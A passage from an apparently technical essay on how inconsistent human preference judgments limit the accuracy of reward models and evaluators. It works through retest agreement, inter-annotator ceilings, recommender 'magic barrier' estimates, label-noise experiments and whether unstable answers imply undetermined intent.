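a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit also makes sense without algebra. Predicting that someone will repeat the answer they gave last time is right with frequency *a*, and a perfect predictor can't do worse.

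Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the upper limit in 1967, in a different setting. They studied the nearest-neighbor method, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar case in its data. With unlimited data, the most similar case becomes practically identical to the new one, so the method amounts to copying an earlier answer to the same question. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, writes the result as

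2E[η(1 − η)] ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

η corresponds to *p*. The left side is the method's error rate, which equals retest disagreement, 1 − a. R\* is the lowest error rate any method could reach, which is 1 − C. Solving for C gives the upper limit above. Cover and Hart assumed that similar cases tend to have similar labels, and Devroye showed that the result holds more generally. A retest doesn't need Cover and Hart's assumption, because the pair is the same both times.

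The same inequality implies a simpler rule, that even a perfect predictor makes at least half as many errors as copying the person's earlier answers does. If people change 32% of their answers, every predictor is wrong at least 16% of the time. The full formula gives a higher minimum of 20%.

### What 68% agreement allows

With retest agreement of 68%, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so the ceiling lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how the person's inconsistency is spread across pairs. If *p* is 0.8 on every pair, the ceiling is 80%. If the person is certain on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%, the ceiling is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, and no method can do better than copying the person's earlier answers. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, agreement is 67% and the ceiling is 75%, between these two cases.

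| Retest agreement | Ceiling if some pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips | Ceiling if *p* is the same on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 58.6% | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 73.9% | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The range is never wider than 12.5 points, but that is often more than the difference between two competing systems.

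More repeats could narrow the range, but a third judgment doesn't help if "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels, because a lean toward A is then indistinguishable from an equally strong lean toward B. If the labels mean something, such as "with memory" and "without memory", and people mostly lean the same way, the share of wins for each side gives extra information.

With four judgments per pair, the two raters differ by only about three percentage points in how often all their answers match, and detecting that would take more than 2,000 pairs. How their answers split is more useful. The rater with a constant *p* splits 3–1 on 44% of pairs and 2–2 on 15%, compared with 32% and 24% for the partly certain rater, so about 150 pairs would be enough to tell them apart. With ten judgments the difference is obvious, since all ten match on 11% of pairs for the rater with a constant *p* and 36% for the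 partly certain rater. But few people would judge the same two responses ten times without remembering their earlier answers.

### How close is the memory-aware reward model?

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the choices in which participants had called one response "much better". It compares the two responses on 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether assumptions about the user are justified, and weights these using other participants' choices. The paper describes the model's accuracy as "approaching" the 73.9% retest agreement on such choices, which suggests that there is almost no room for improvement.

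But 73.9% is only the lowest ceiling consistent with this level of agreement. The ceiling could be as high as 84.6%, which would put the model almost 12 points below it. Always choosing the response without memory would have scored 55.0%, so the model has made between 60% and 94% of the possible improvement on that rule.

The 94% is hard to believe. For the ceiling to be 73.9%, participants would have to be certain about 48% of the pairs and guess on the rest. To score 72.8%, the model would then have to get about 98% of the certain pairs right, which would be remarkable for a weighted sum of 12 features fitted without any of the test participants' choices. A rule based only on which language model wrote the pair, picking the side that turned out to be more popular for that model, would already score 64%.

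The other end of the range doesn't fit the data perfectly either. If *p* were the same on every pair, a perfect predictor would score 84.6% on any subset of them. The reward model scored 88.8% on the quarter of pairs (about 73) where it was most confident. The higher score could be luck with so few pairs, but it would be surprising if the rater were equally consistent on every pair. The ceiling is probably somewhere inside the range.

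The range is uncertain because it depends on 46 repeated comparisons by at most ten people. The 95% interval for their agreement with themselves runs from 60% to 84%, so the highest attainable score could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. The model's score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

Ties could also change the range. Some of the 12 changed answers may have been moves to "about the same", which isn't an option in a two-way choice. If four were, excluding them raises agreement to 34 of 42, or 81%, and the ceiling lies between 81% and 89%.

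The formula for the upper limit treats the two answers as interchangeable, but the researchers selected these pairs because the original answer was "much better", while the repeat could be of any strength. People may be most predictable when they feel strongly. Suppose people pick the response they usually prefer in 90% of "much better" answers and 80% of repeat answers. Agreement would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, as in the study, yet a perfect predictor of the "much better" answers would score 90%.

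Leaving out the slight preferences also raised the ceiling, by making the question easier. Agreement on slight preferences was 58.6%, so their ceiling is between 59% and 71%. The ceiling would be about 65% to 78% for a mix of strong and slight preferences in the proportions that seem to have occurred in the main data. Researchers can reasonably test a model on the clear cases, but the score then describes only those cases. A working assistant can't skip the others, because nobody knows how strongly a user will feel about a comparison until the user has made it.

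Anything that distorts retest agreement also distorts the ceiling estimated from it. If a rater with a *p* of 0.8 reverses their leaning on a tenth of the pairs before the retest, agreement falls to 64%, which implies a ceiling of at most 77%, although a perfect predictor could still match 80% of the original answers. Memory of the original answers raises agreement and makes the ceiling look too high.

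### A higher ceiling can come from the wrong information

A ceiling also depends on the information the predictor is given. A rater might find two responses equally good but pick whichever comes first 80% of the time. If the predictor isn't given the layout, *p* is 0.5 and the ceiling is 50%. If it is, it can always predict the first response and score 80%, without any information about what the rater wants. This improvement is worthless for an intent-based score. Researchers can prevent it by hiding the layout from the predictor and randomizing it for the rater.

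Knowing a person's circumstances can raise the highest attainable score above the limit calculated from their answers alone. A system that could tell when a user was in a hurry might correctly predict that they would want the shorter response today and the longer one tomorrow. The user would look inconsistent on a retest, but some of that variation would be predictable.

### Predicting probabilities and ratings

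Retest agreement leaves the ceiling on accuracy uncertain, but it exactly determines the best possible score on another measure. Suppose that, instead of naming a winner, a system states the probability that the person will pick A, and the researchers score it by the squared difference from what happened (1 if the person picked A, 0 if not). The best strategy is to state the true *p*, and the average squared error is then

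E[p(1 − p)] = (1 − a) / 2

With 68% agreement, this is 0.16 for both raters above. It is 0.8 × 0.2 on every pair for the rater with a constant *p*, and 0.5 × 0.5 on 64% of pairs for the partly certain rater. A team with only one repeat per pair could therefore work out how good a system's probabilities might get, but not how often its picks might be right.

Ratings have a similar limit. If each rating is the sum of a person's stable opinion of the response and random noise, reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stable opinion. When the person rates the same responses twice, and the noise is independent and equally large each time, the correlation between the two sets of ratings estimates reliability.

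A perfect predictor can do better than that correlation, because two ratings both contain noise and the predictor's scores contain none. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that predict how authentic images look, gives the standard result from test theory: the correlation between an observed score and the true one equals the square root of the reliability. The proof is short. If T is the stable opinion and X the rating, noise that is unrelated to T adds nothing to their covariance, which is just the variance of T. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

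correlation(T, X) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

In the Estonian subjectivity study, the two annotators' earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.58 and 0.42. If those figures are their reliabilities, a perfect predictor could reach correlations of at most 0.76 and 0.65 with a single set of their ratings. For the translation scores repeated after two months, the correlation of 0.40 gives a maximum of 0.63. These maximums may be too low, because some opinions may really have changed in the months between ratings.

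*SCRIBE* (2026) gives √ICC(1,n) as the highest correlation attainable with the mean of *n* ratings, where ICC(1,n), the intraclass correlation, is the reliability of that mean. Setting *n* to 1 gives the limit for a single rating. But researchers usually calculate the ICC from ratings by different people, so differences of taste count as noise. Calculating the limit for one person requires repeated ratings by that person.

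An automatic grader may also give different scores to the same response, which lowers the limit further. The image study multiplies the reliability of the human ratings by the reliability of the model before taking the square root. For example, if a person's ratings have a reliability of 0.40 and a grader's have a reliability of 0.80, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.57.

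### The "magic barrier" in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems found the same limit much earlier and called it the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the lowest error that any recommendation algorithm can expect, and estimates it from the opinions users gave when asked again about films they had already rated. A companion study, *Users and Noise* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012), describes the barrier mathematically and estimates it for a commercial movie site.

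The usual measure in this field is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The best prediction is the average rating the person would give if asked many times. The remaining error comes from the person's own variation, so the lowest attainable RMSE is the square root of the average variance of repeated ratings. This minimum differs between people, and *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) treats each user's inconsistency as a lower bound on the error for that user.

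*The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) measured this variation in 67 people, who rated five trailers five times each on a five-star scale. Other trailers came in between to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. In 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer, the five ratings weren't all the same. The researchers estimated a barrier of 0.73 stars from those 213 cases alone. Including the other 122 would bring it closer to 0.6.

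Jasberg and Sizov then asked whether the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had reached the barrier. Nobody had asked Netflix users to rate films repeatedly, so they gave each of the 2.8 million test ratings a random variance drawn from their own experiment. This put the barrier at an RMSE of 0.669, well below the winner's 0.857. By their test, the gap was only just large enough to distinguish from random error. But they seem to have taken the square root of a standard deviation as if it were a variance, and without that mistake the gap is very large compared with the random error. The weak point is the assumption that 67 people rating trailers in a survey vary as much as Netflix customers rating films at home.

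Jasberg and Sizov's more important argument is that systems near the barrier are hard to rank. A published score comes from one round of ratings, and another round from the same people would give a slightly different score. When they compared three artificial recommenders on repeated ratings from the same people, they got three different rankings. One recommender was the best possible by construction, but it came second in one of the rankings.

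They conclude that the better systems become, the harder they are to tell apart. This is true for a fixed amount of data, though more ratings would still reveal a real difference in average performance. For two-way choices where *p* is 0.8 for every pair, distinguishing a perfect predictor from one that scored one percentage point lower on the same pairs would take about 1,300 judgments. The memory-aware reward model had 291. If two such models scored 79% and 80%, there would be little reason to prefer either.

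Some researchers try to remove the noise instead. In *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering*, Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues (2025) combine several algorithms that flag suspicious ratings, while trying to keep preferences that are surprising but real. Cleaner training data may well help a system, but removing suspicious ratings from the test data too raises the attainable score, just as dropping slight preferences did.

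### Ceilings based on disagreement between people

Most published ceilings come from different people judging the same item, because researchers usually have this kind of data. Researchers often mistake the agreement between two people for the highest accuracy a model could reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers called this a "practical upper bound" for their preference model, which scored 65.7%, and concluded that most of its remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs.

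The inequality for retests also applies here, with *p* as the share of experts who prefer a report. With agreement of 71.4%, the ceiling is at least 71.4%, and a perfect predictor of one randomly chosen expert could reach up to 82.7%. If the labels are majority votes, the ceiling could be even higher. The model could therefore be anywhere from 6 to more than 17 points below its ceiling, and ambiguity may explain much less of its error than the researchers thought.

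*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same thing with simulations. Its models could agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agreed with each other, especially when the annotators were noisy. Real systems do this too. Four people labeled 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), with an average kappa of 0.53 between them. An AI judge had a kappa of 0.73 with their majority label, higher than any two of the people had with each other. Its kappa with each individual was only 0.53 to 0.58, so the higher figure doesn't make it a superhuman judge of images. It agreed more with the majority label because that label is less noisy than one person's.

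*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) avoids the confusion by reporting two figures: the correlation between a typical person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, and √ICC(1,k), the highest correlation a model could reach with the average of *k* ratings. A model can exceed the first and still be well below the second.

Even a correct calculation from different people's judgments measures something different from a retest. If four users in five always prefer A and the fifth always prefers B, a system given only these shares can match 80% of users by always choosing A, while one that can also identify each user can match all of them. If instead every user has a *p* of 0.8, identifying the user doesn't help, and neither system can be expected to match more than 80% of judgments.

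Disagreement between people therefore limits a system that treats all users alike. An intent-based score concerns the user who asked the question, so its limit depends on how often that user would give the same answer again. The memory-aware reward model falls between these cases because it receives a user's question and stored facts but has learned nothing from that user's earlier choices. Its limit could be lower than the limit estimated from the retest.

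### Using the same votes twice

Suppose five people vote on each pair and a researcher wants to know how often a typical voter sides with the majority. Dividing the winner's votes by five makes agreement look too high, because each voter is part of the majority they are being compared with. If all five flipped coins, the winner would still average 3.4 votes, or 69%.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *TASTE*, a study of AI-generated graphic design. Five professional designers compared images on each of nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, and on average 74.1% of votes went to the winner. The researchers called this the single-rater ceiling and described it as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. They compared it with their best preference model, which scored 61.1%.

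Their vote counts allow the comparison they described. On 17.3% of pairs all five designers agreed, so each matches the other four. On the 36.1% that split 4–1, four of the five do. On the 46.6% that split 3–2, a designer on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, which counts as half a match, and a designer on the losing side faces a majority for the other image. The average is

0.173 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 60.2%

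So a single designer matches the rest of the panel about 60% of the time, not 74%. The model that seemed to be 13 points short of a human designer was roughly level with one. The majority of five people is a little steadier than the majority of four, so the targets may differ slightly, but that can't account for the 14-point gap between the two estimates.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) has a related problem. The study tested how well automatic metrics predict which of two synthetic voices listeners prefer, and defined the human ceiling as the share of listeners who agree with the majority. It measured that ceiling only on pairs with a clear majority, but scored the metrics on all pairs that had a winner. On recordings with obvious defects, one metric scored 90.9%, above the human ceiling of 88.7%.

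On recordings from commercial systems, the best metric scored 52.8% against their ceiling of 76.4%. But the listeners had hardly any shared preference. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each pair into random halves, the two halves chose the same winner only 53% of the time. By the inequality above, even a perfect predictor could match the choice of half the listeners at most 62% of the time. The full panel's choice would be somewhat easier to predict, but 76.4% is still far too high a standard.

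The remedy is to estimate the ceiling from one set of judgments and test against it with another. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, did this for emotion labels on short texts, using one group of each text's annotators to estimate how people label it and the other group's labels for testing. This prevents the estimate from fitting chance variation in particular votes.

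Each text had only about three annotators, so the answer depended heavily on the statistical method used to fill in the missing information. For the same classifier, the estimated share of errors that no system could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%. A share of 103% would mean that the classifier had beaten a perfect predictor, which Inoshita rightly treats as a warning sign. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable.

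The same choice arises on a smaller scale when one person is retested. If a researcher estimates the ceiling from two answers per pair and tests on those same answers, an ideal predictor gets full marks when they match and half marks when they don't. With 68% agreement, that gives 84%, but a real predictor could reach at most 80% on new answers. If the researcher instead uses the first answer to predict the second, the result is 68%, the lowest the ceiling could be.

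## What more judgments can and cannot correct

If a person picks response A over response B 80% of the time, no system that knows only this can predict their next choice more than 80% of the time. But researchers can also ask the person several times and grade the system against the most common answer. If the person judges the pair three times and the answers are independent, A wins the majority with probability

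0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

A system that always predicts A would match the majority of five judgments 94.2% of the time, but it would still match only 80% of the single answers.

| Choice probability *p* | One judgment | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

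Weak preferences take many more judgments to recover. At a *p* of 0.6, it takes about 40 judgments for the majority to match the person's usual choice 90% of the time. At 0.5, the person has no usual choice, and the majority of any number of judgments is as random as a single judgment.

Retest agreement alone therefore doesn't show how much repetition would help. A rater with a *p* of 0.8 on every pair agrees with themselves 68% of the time, and so does a rater who is certain on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Collecting five answers per pair raises a perfect predictor's score from 80% to 94% for the first rater but leaves it at 68% for the second.

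### Repeating the question to one person

These figures assume independent answers, but one person's repeated answers rarely are. The best evidence comes from other tasks. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge whether two photos showed the same person, using the same 80 pairs three times in one session. Participants were right 81.8% of the time in the first round, and averaging each person's three answers raised this to 84.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time. But participants got about 6% of the pairs wrong in all three rounds, roughly ten times the rate expected from independent mistakes.

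Averaging the answers of three different people worked better, at 88.5%. Everyone judging whether two photos show the same person is trying to reach the same answer, but a second user's preference is weak evidence of what the first user wanted, so averaging across people is less useful for an intent-based score.

A longer gap between one person's answers might make them more independent. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed the answers to general knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two guesses helped more when three weeks separated them. But Carragher and Hancock found no clear extra benefit when they spread their three rounds over three weeks.

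Repeating a judgment also adds nothing when people are very consistent. In Fiechter and Kornell's *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. Averaging each person's estimates improved accuracy, but not after practice with feedback, because people then gave almost the same estimate every time.

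### Averaging ratings

For ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging *k* judgments from the same rater leaves the rater's stable opinion unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by *k*. This assumes that the noise is independent and equally large each time, so averaging helps less when the rater remembers an earlier score.

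The table starts from a reliability of 0.40, the correlation between translation scores that the same annotators gave two months apart. The last column is the square root of the reliability.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

### Ranking two assistants

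Developers often care less about any one answer than about which of two assistants is better. Suppose users usually prefer assistant X's response on 60% of prompts and assistant Y's on the other 40%, and every rater has a *p* of 0.8 for the response they usually prefer. The share of comparisons that X wins is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

X still comes out ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 6. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. To detect the lead with 80% power, perfectly consistent raters would need about 190 comparisons and these raters about 540, or 2.8 times as many.

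Those comparisons should come from different prompts. If raters judged each prompt three times and the researchers kept the majority choice, X would win about 58% of prompts. The study would then need only about 310 prompts, but 930 judgments.

Whether it is better to collect more items or more ratings per item depends on the metric used to compare models. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on datasets of toxic and offensive text, then compared a near-perfect model with a slightly worse one. Adding items helped more when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the average human rating, while adding ratings per item helped more when they measured the average size of each model's errors. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings of each to detect the difference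 in average error. A small change in an item's average rating changes the size of a model's error but seldom changes which model is closer.

Inconsistency can also reverse a ranking if raters are surer about one assistant's wins than the other's. Suppose users slightly prefer X on 60% of prompts, with a *p* of 0.6, and strongly prefer Y on the rest, with a *p* of 0.9. X then wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of comparisons, and collecting more of them only makes that estimate more precise. This may still be the right result, since it gives strong preferences more weight. But anyone who wants to know which assistant users prefer on more prompts would have to repeat the judgments on each prompt.

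### A stable ranking from answers that are hard to predict

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied whether an advertisement should go before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve annotators compared versions of the same response with the ad in different places, sometimes labeled as sponsored. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version they preferred overall.

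To check whether the results would repeat, the researchers split the 258 conversations into random halves, estimated in each half how much people liked each of the four positions, and correlated the two sets of estimates. They did this 100 times and used the Spearman–Brown formula (*k* = 2) to adjust for each half containing only half the data. Reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship label and 0.966 without it.

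Individual answers were much harder to predict. Across all six questions, the best model chose correctly between "A", "B" and "tie" only 50.5% of the time with the label and 55.8% without it. The researchers had trained this model on part of the same dataset.

Ai and colleagues warn that their reliability estimates "do not define a human performance ceiling". The estimates describe four averages. Each half of the data contained about 770 comparisons of overall preference for each labeling condition, so a person could waver on many of them without changing the averages much. The annotators also almost certainly worked on both halves, so any habit they shared would make the halves agree more closely.

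### How a reward model can be more accurate than its labels

A reward model can average out errors even when each pair has only one label, because it learns from many similar pairs. Suppose developers have 1,000 pairs in which one response answers the question and the other doesn't, and users always want the answer. Distracted annotators pick the wrong response in 200 of these pairs, at random. Nothing in the text distinguishes those 200 pairs, so a model that learns general features can't reproduce the mistakes. It fits the labels best by scoring the response that answers the question about 1.39 higher in every pair, which corresponds to the 80% of labels that favored it. The model then picks the right response in all 1,000 pairs, including the 200 that were mislabeled.

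More generally, if a share ε of labels flips at random, a choice probability of *p* becomes

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

If fewer than half the labels flip, *p*′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as *p*, so the same response should still get the higher score. But the gap between the scores shrinks. If *p* is 0.9 and 20% of labels flip, *p*′ is 0.74 and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

More judgments can average out errors even when the errors are more common on some pairs than others. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers simulated Bradley–Terry choices, which are wrong mostly when the two responses have similar scores. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noise-free labels, though a little less closely, and the researchers suspect the noise takes more comparisons to average out. A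 model that trains too long on a small dataset could instead memorize the wrong labels.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between responses from an AI assistant. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes on them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

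| Labels swapped | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell much faster. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Wu treats this as a hidden loss of signal, but the gap should shrink somewhat when a model learns from less consistent labels. Halving every score gap also would not change which response the model prefers.

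However, with 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. About 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

"Right" here means matching the original, unswapped labels on 8,552 test pairs, and those labels contain errors too. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels are noise, citing 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. That estimate looks low, because two people who make independent errors at the same rate and agree 63% of the time would each be wrong about 24% of the time.

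Errors in the test labels also make differences in accuracy look smaller. If a share *e* of them is wrong at random, a model whose real accuracy is *t* will appear to score

e + (1 − 2e)t

With *e* at 24%, a measured fall of 4.5 points would correspond to a true fall of about 9. The same formula suggests that the smaller model, which scored roughly 67% against the test labels before any swaps, was right about 83% of the time, which would make it more accurate than its own labels. These estimates are rough because models and annotators are probably less accurate on the same pairs.

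Wu also reversed labels selectively. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, and the model ranked 23% differently. This is worrying because people are most likely to waver on close pairs, but the experiment overstates the damage that ordinary wavering would cause. Someone who can't decide gives a random answer, which would reverse only about half of those labels. Wu reversed all of them, which teaches a model the opposite preference instead of a weaker one.

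To see whether swapped labels lead to worse responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, as expected when labels carry no information. But the scores that the model gave its own picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so they did not reveal the problem. Its scores were not random either, because it tended to rank longer responses higher.

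### Training methods that allow for errors

Developers can also change the training to give doubtful labels less influence. One option is to train the model toward a less certain target when the annotator's preference is weaker, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this option in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, but object that developers choose the percentages by intuition. They propose a method that learns the boundaries between preference levels from the data. Developers could also base the percentages on retests. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, suggests about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

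Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate the chance that each label is wrong. They assume that an annotator first forms a true preference, and that something such as a distraction then flips the label with probability ε. If the model gives the labeled winner a probability *p* of being truly preferred, the probability of seeing that label is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

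Training maximizes this instead of *p*. The effect is to multiply the pair's usual influence on training by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

If ε is 0.2, the pair keeps 73% of its influence when the model agrees with the label (*p* = 0.9) and 23% when the model disagrees (*p* = 0.1). At an ε of 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 training pushes the model toward the rejected response.

On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the method reached 70.8% accuracy with a small language model, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training and 54.1% for the best alternative. But the researchers added the flips themselves, using a formula based on features such as response length, and their method then used length to look for flips. They measured accuracy on pairs without added flips, after removing close calls. UltraFeedback's original labels also come from an AI model's ratings, so this experiment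 provides little evidence about how people change their minds.

A person who prefers A 80% of the time and a person who always prefers A but misclicks 20% of the time produce A and B labels at the same rates. A plain retest can't distinguish them either, since both would agree with themselves 68% of the time. The method has to assume that flips depend on particular features, and if those features also affect what people want, it will "correct" real preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward modeling methods that rely on estimated flip rates can be brittle because the rates are hard to identify.

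The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* needs several people's votes on each pair. It assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be a tie, and that each annotator has their own error rates. It starts with a guess at the true preferences, then repeats two steps until the estimates settle: it estimates how often each annotator departs from the true preferences, and it uses those error rates to improve the guess. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training. The adjustment is fairly mild, since an evenly split pair still gets 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

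In one comparison on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the method raised a model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the pairs on which annotators were least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. With another base model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

"Reliable" here means agreeing with other people, not with oneself. An annotator who always prefers short responses could have perfect retest agreement and still get a low reliability score if most of the others prefer long ones. One of the study's two datasets didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity. For an intent-based score, weighting annotators this way could discount the user who asked the question because other people wanted something else.

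### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging more judgments reduces errors that cancel out. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but raters pick the response on the left 55% of the time. If assistant X always appears on the left, it will win about 55% of comparisons however many people vote. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error is only about one point, so X would clearly appear to be better. The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't help, because it treats any consistent habit as part of the rater's stable opinion.

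A good design can remove this error from the ranking. If each assistant appears on the left half the time, the position habit helps both equally. Ai and colleagues randomized the sides and included a term for order in their statistical model. Balancing doesn't make any single judgment more accurate, though, and the habit still adds noise, which takes more comparisons to overcome.

In the face-matching study, averaging did not remove an error that participants shared. As the session went on, they became more likely to answer "same person". Averaging three answers from one person raised accuracy on photos of the same person from 85.0% to 92.2%, but lowered it on photos of different people from 78.7% to 75.8%. The tendency to answer "same" was just as strong when three different people's answers were averaged. When participants did one round a week, this tendency grew less, and averaging a person's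 answers improved accuracy on both kinds of pair. Shorter sessions might also help people who judge chatbot responses, and showing each rater the pairs in a different random order would stop any drift from always affecting the same pairs.

Inconsistency tied to lenient ratings is harder to deal with. The half of PluriHarms raters who looked less consistent also gave lower harm scores, so dropping them might reduce noise but would also raise the overall average by 6.6 points. If the same people rate both assistants, a constant difference in leniency cancels out of the comparison. It still affects absolute scores, and it can change the result when a response must pass a fixed threshold. Researchers could subtract each rater's average, but lenient raters may sincerely think the requests are less harmful, and the adjustment would remove that opinion from the data.

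Some errors that raters share come from features of the responses themselves. If raters overvalue length, for example, researchers can't randomize which response is longer without rewriting it. They can compare responses of similar length or adjust for length statistically, but some users really do want the longer answer, and researchers can't tell from the votes alone which users those are.

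## Whether unstable judgments show that intent is undetermined

If a user picks response A on Monday and response B on Thursday, an intent-based score has to treat one of those answers as right. One could argue that neither is:

1. The user's judgment is the evidence of what they wanted.
2. On some pairs, the judgment changes even though the user has learned nothing new.
3. So on those pairs, there is no fact about which response the user wanted.

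If a user's unstable judgments about a pair of responses show that their intent is undetermined, a system that fails to predict their choice hasn't made a mistake, because there was no definite intent to predict.

### Testing each step

The first step is roughly true of how developers collect data, but judgments aren't the only evidence of what someone wanted. Users also send corrections and complaints, and then succeed or fail at their task. Someone might waver between two explanations of a spreadsheet formula even though only one would get the spreadsheet to work.

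The second step is hard to establish for any particular pair. A user who judges again after several days may have forgotten why they asked, so they can lose information even if they gain none. A changed answer also doesn't show that a pair differs from the others. A rater whose preference is equally strong on every pair will still change some answers, because they will sometimes happen to make the less likely choice in one of the two judgments.

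The third step infers from unstable judgments that there is no fact about whether the user wanted A. This follows only if nothing but the user's judgments could make it true that they wanted A. Otherwise, the judgments could be inconsistent measurements of a real intent, just as a bathroom scale can give three different readings for a person whose weight hasn't changed.

That premise has some appeal in matters of taste, since it's hard to say what liking one poem more than another would be, other than a tendency to pick it. But a tendency is itself a fact, and someone who would pick A 80% of the time leans toward A, whatever they pick today. So the argument only has force when *p* is close to 0.5. Even then, the user may be indifferent, in which case it is a definite fact about what they wanted that either response would do.

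Someone who thinks intent is undetermined could reply that we know people have weights because different scales agree, while different ways of asking about preferences often give conflicting answers. This is a fair point. Whether anything stable lies behind a person's judgments is partly an empirical question, and a changed answer has at least four possible explanations.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

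In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

If the first umpire is right about preferences, they exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can. This explanation is stronger than it may look, because errors in reporting a stable preference can resemble a real change. Psychologists long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In a typical experiment, people rated some paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated all the paintings again. Their ratings went up for the chosen painting and down for the rejected one.

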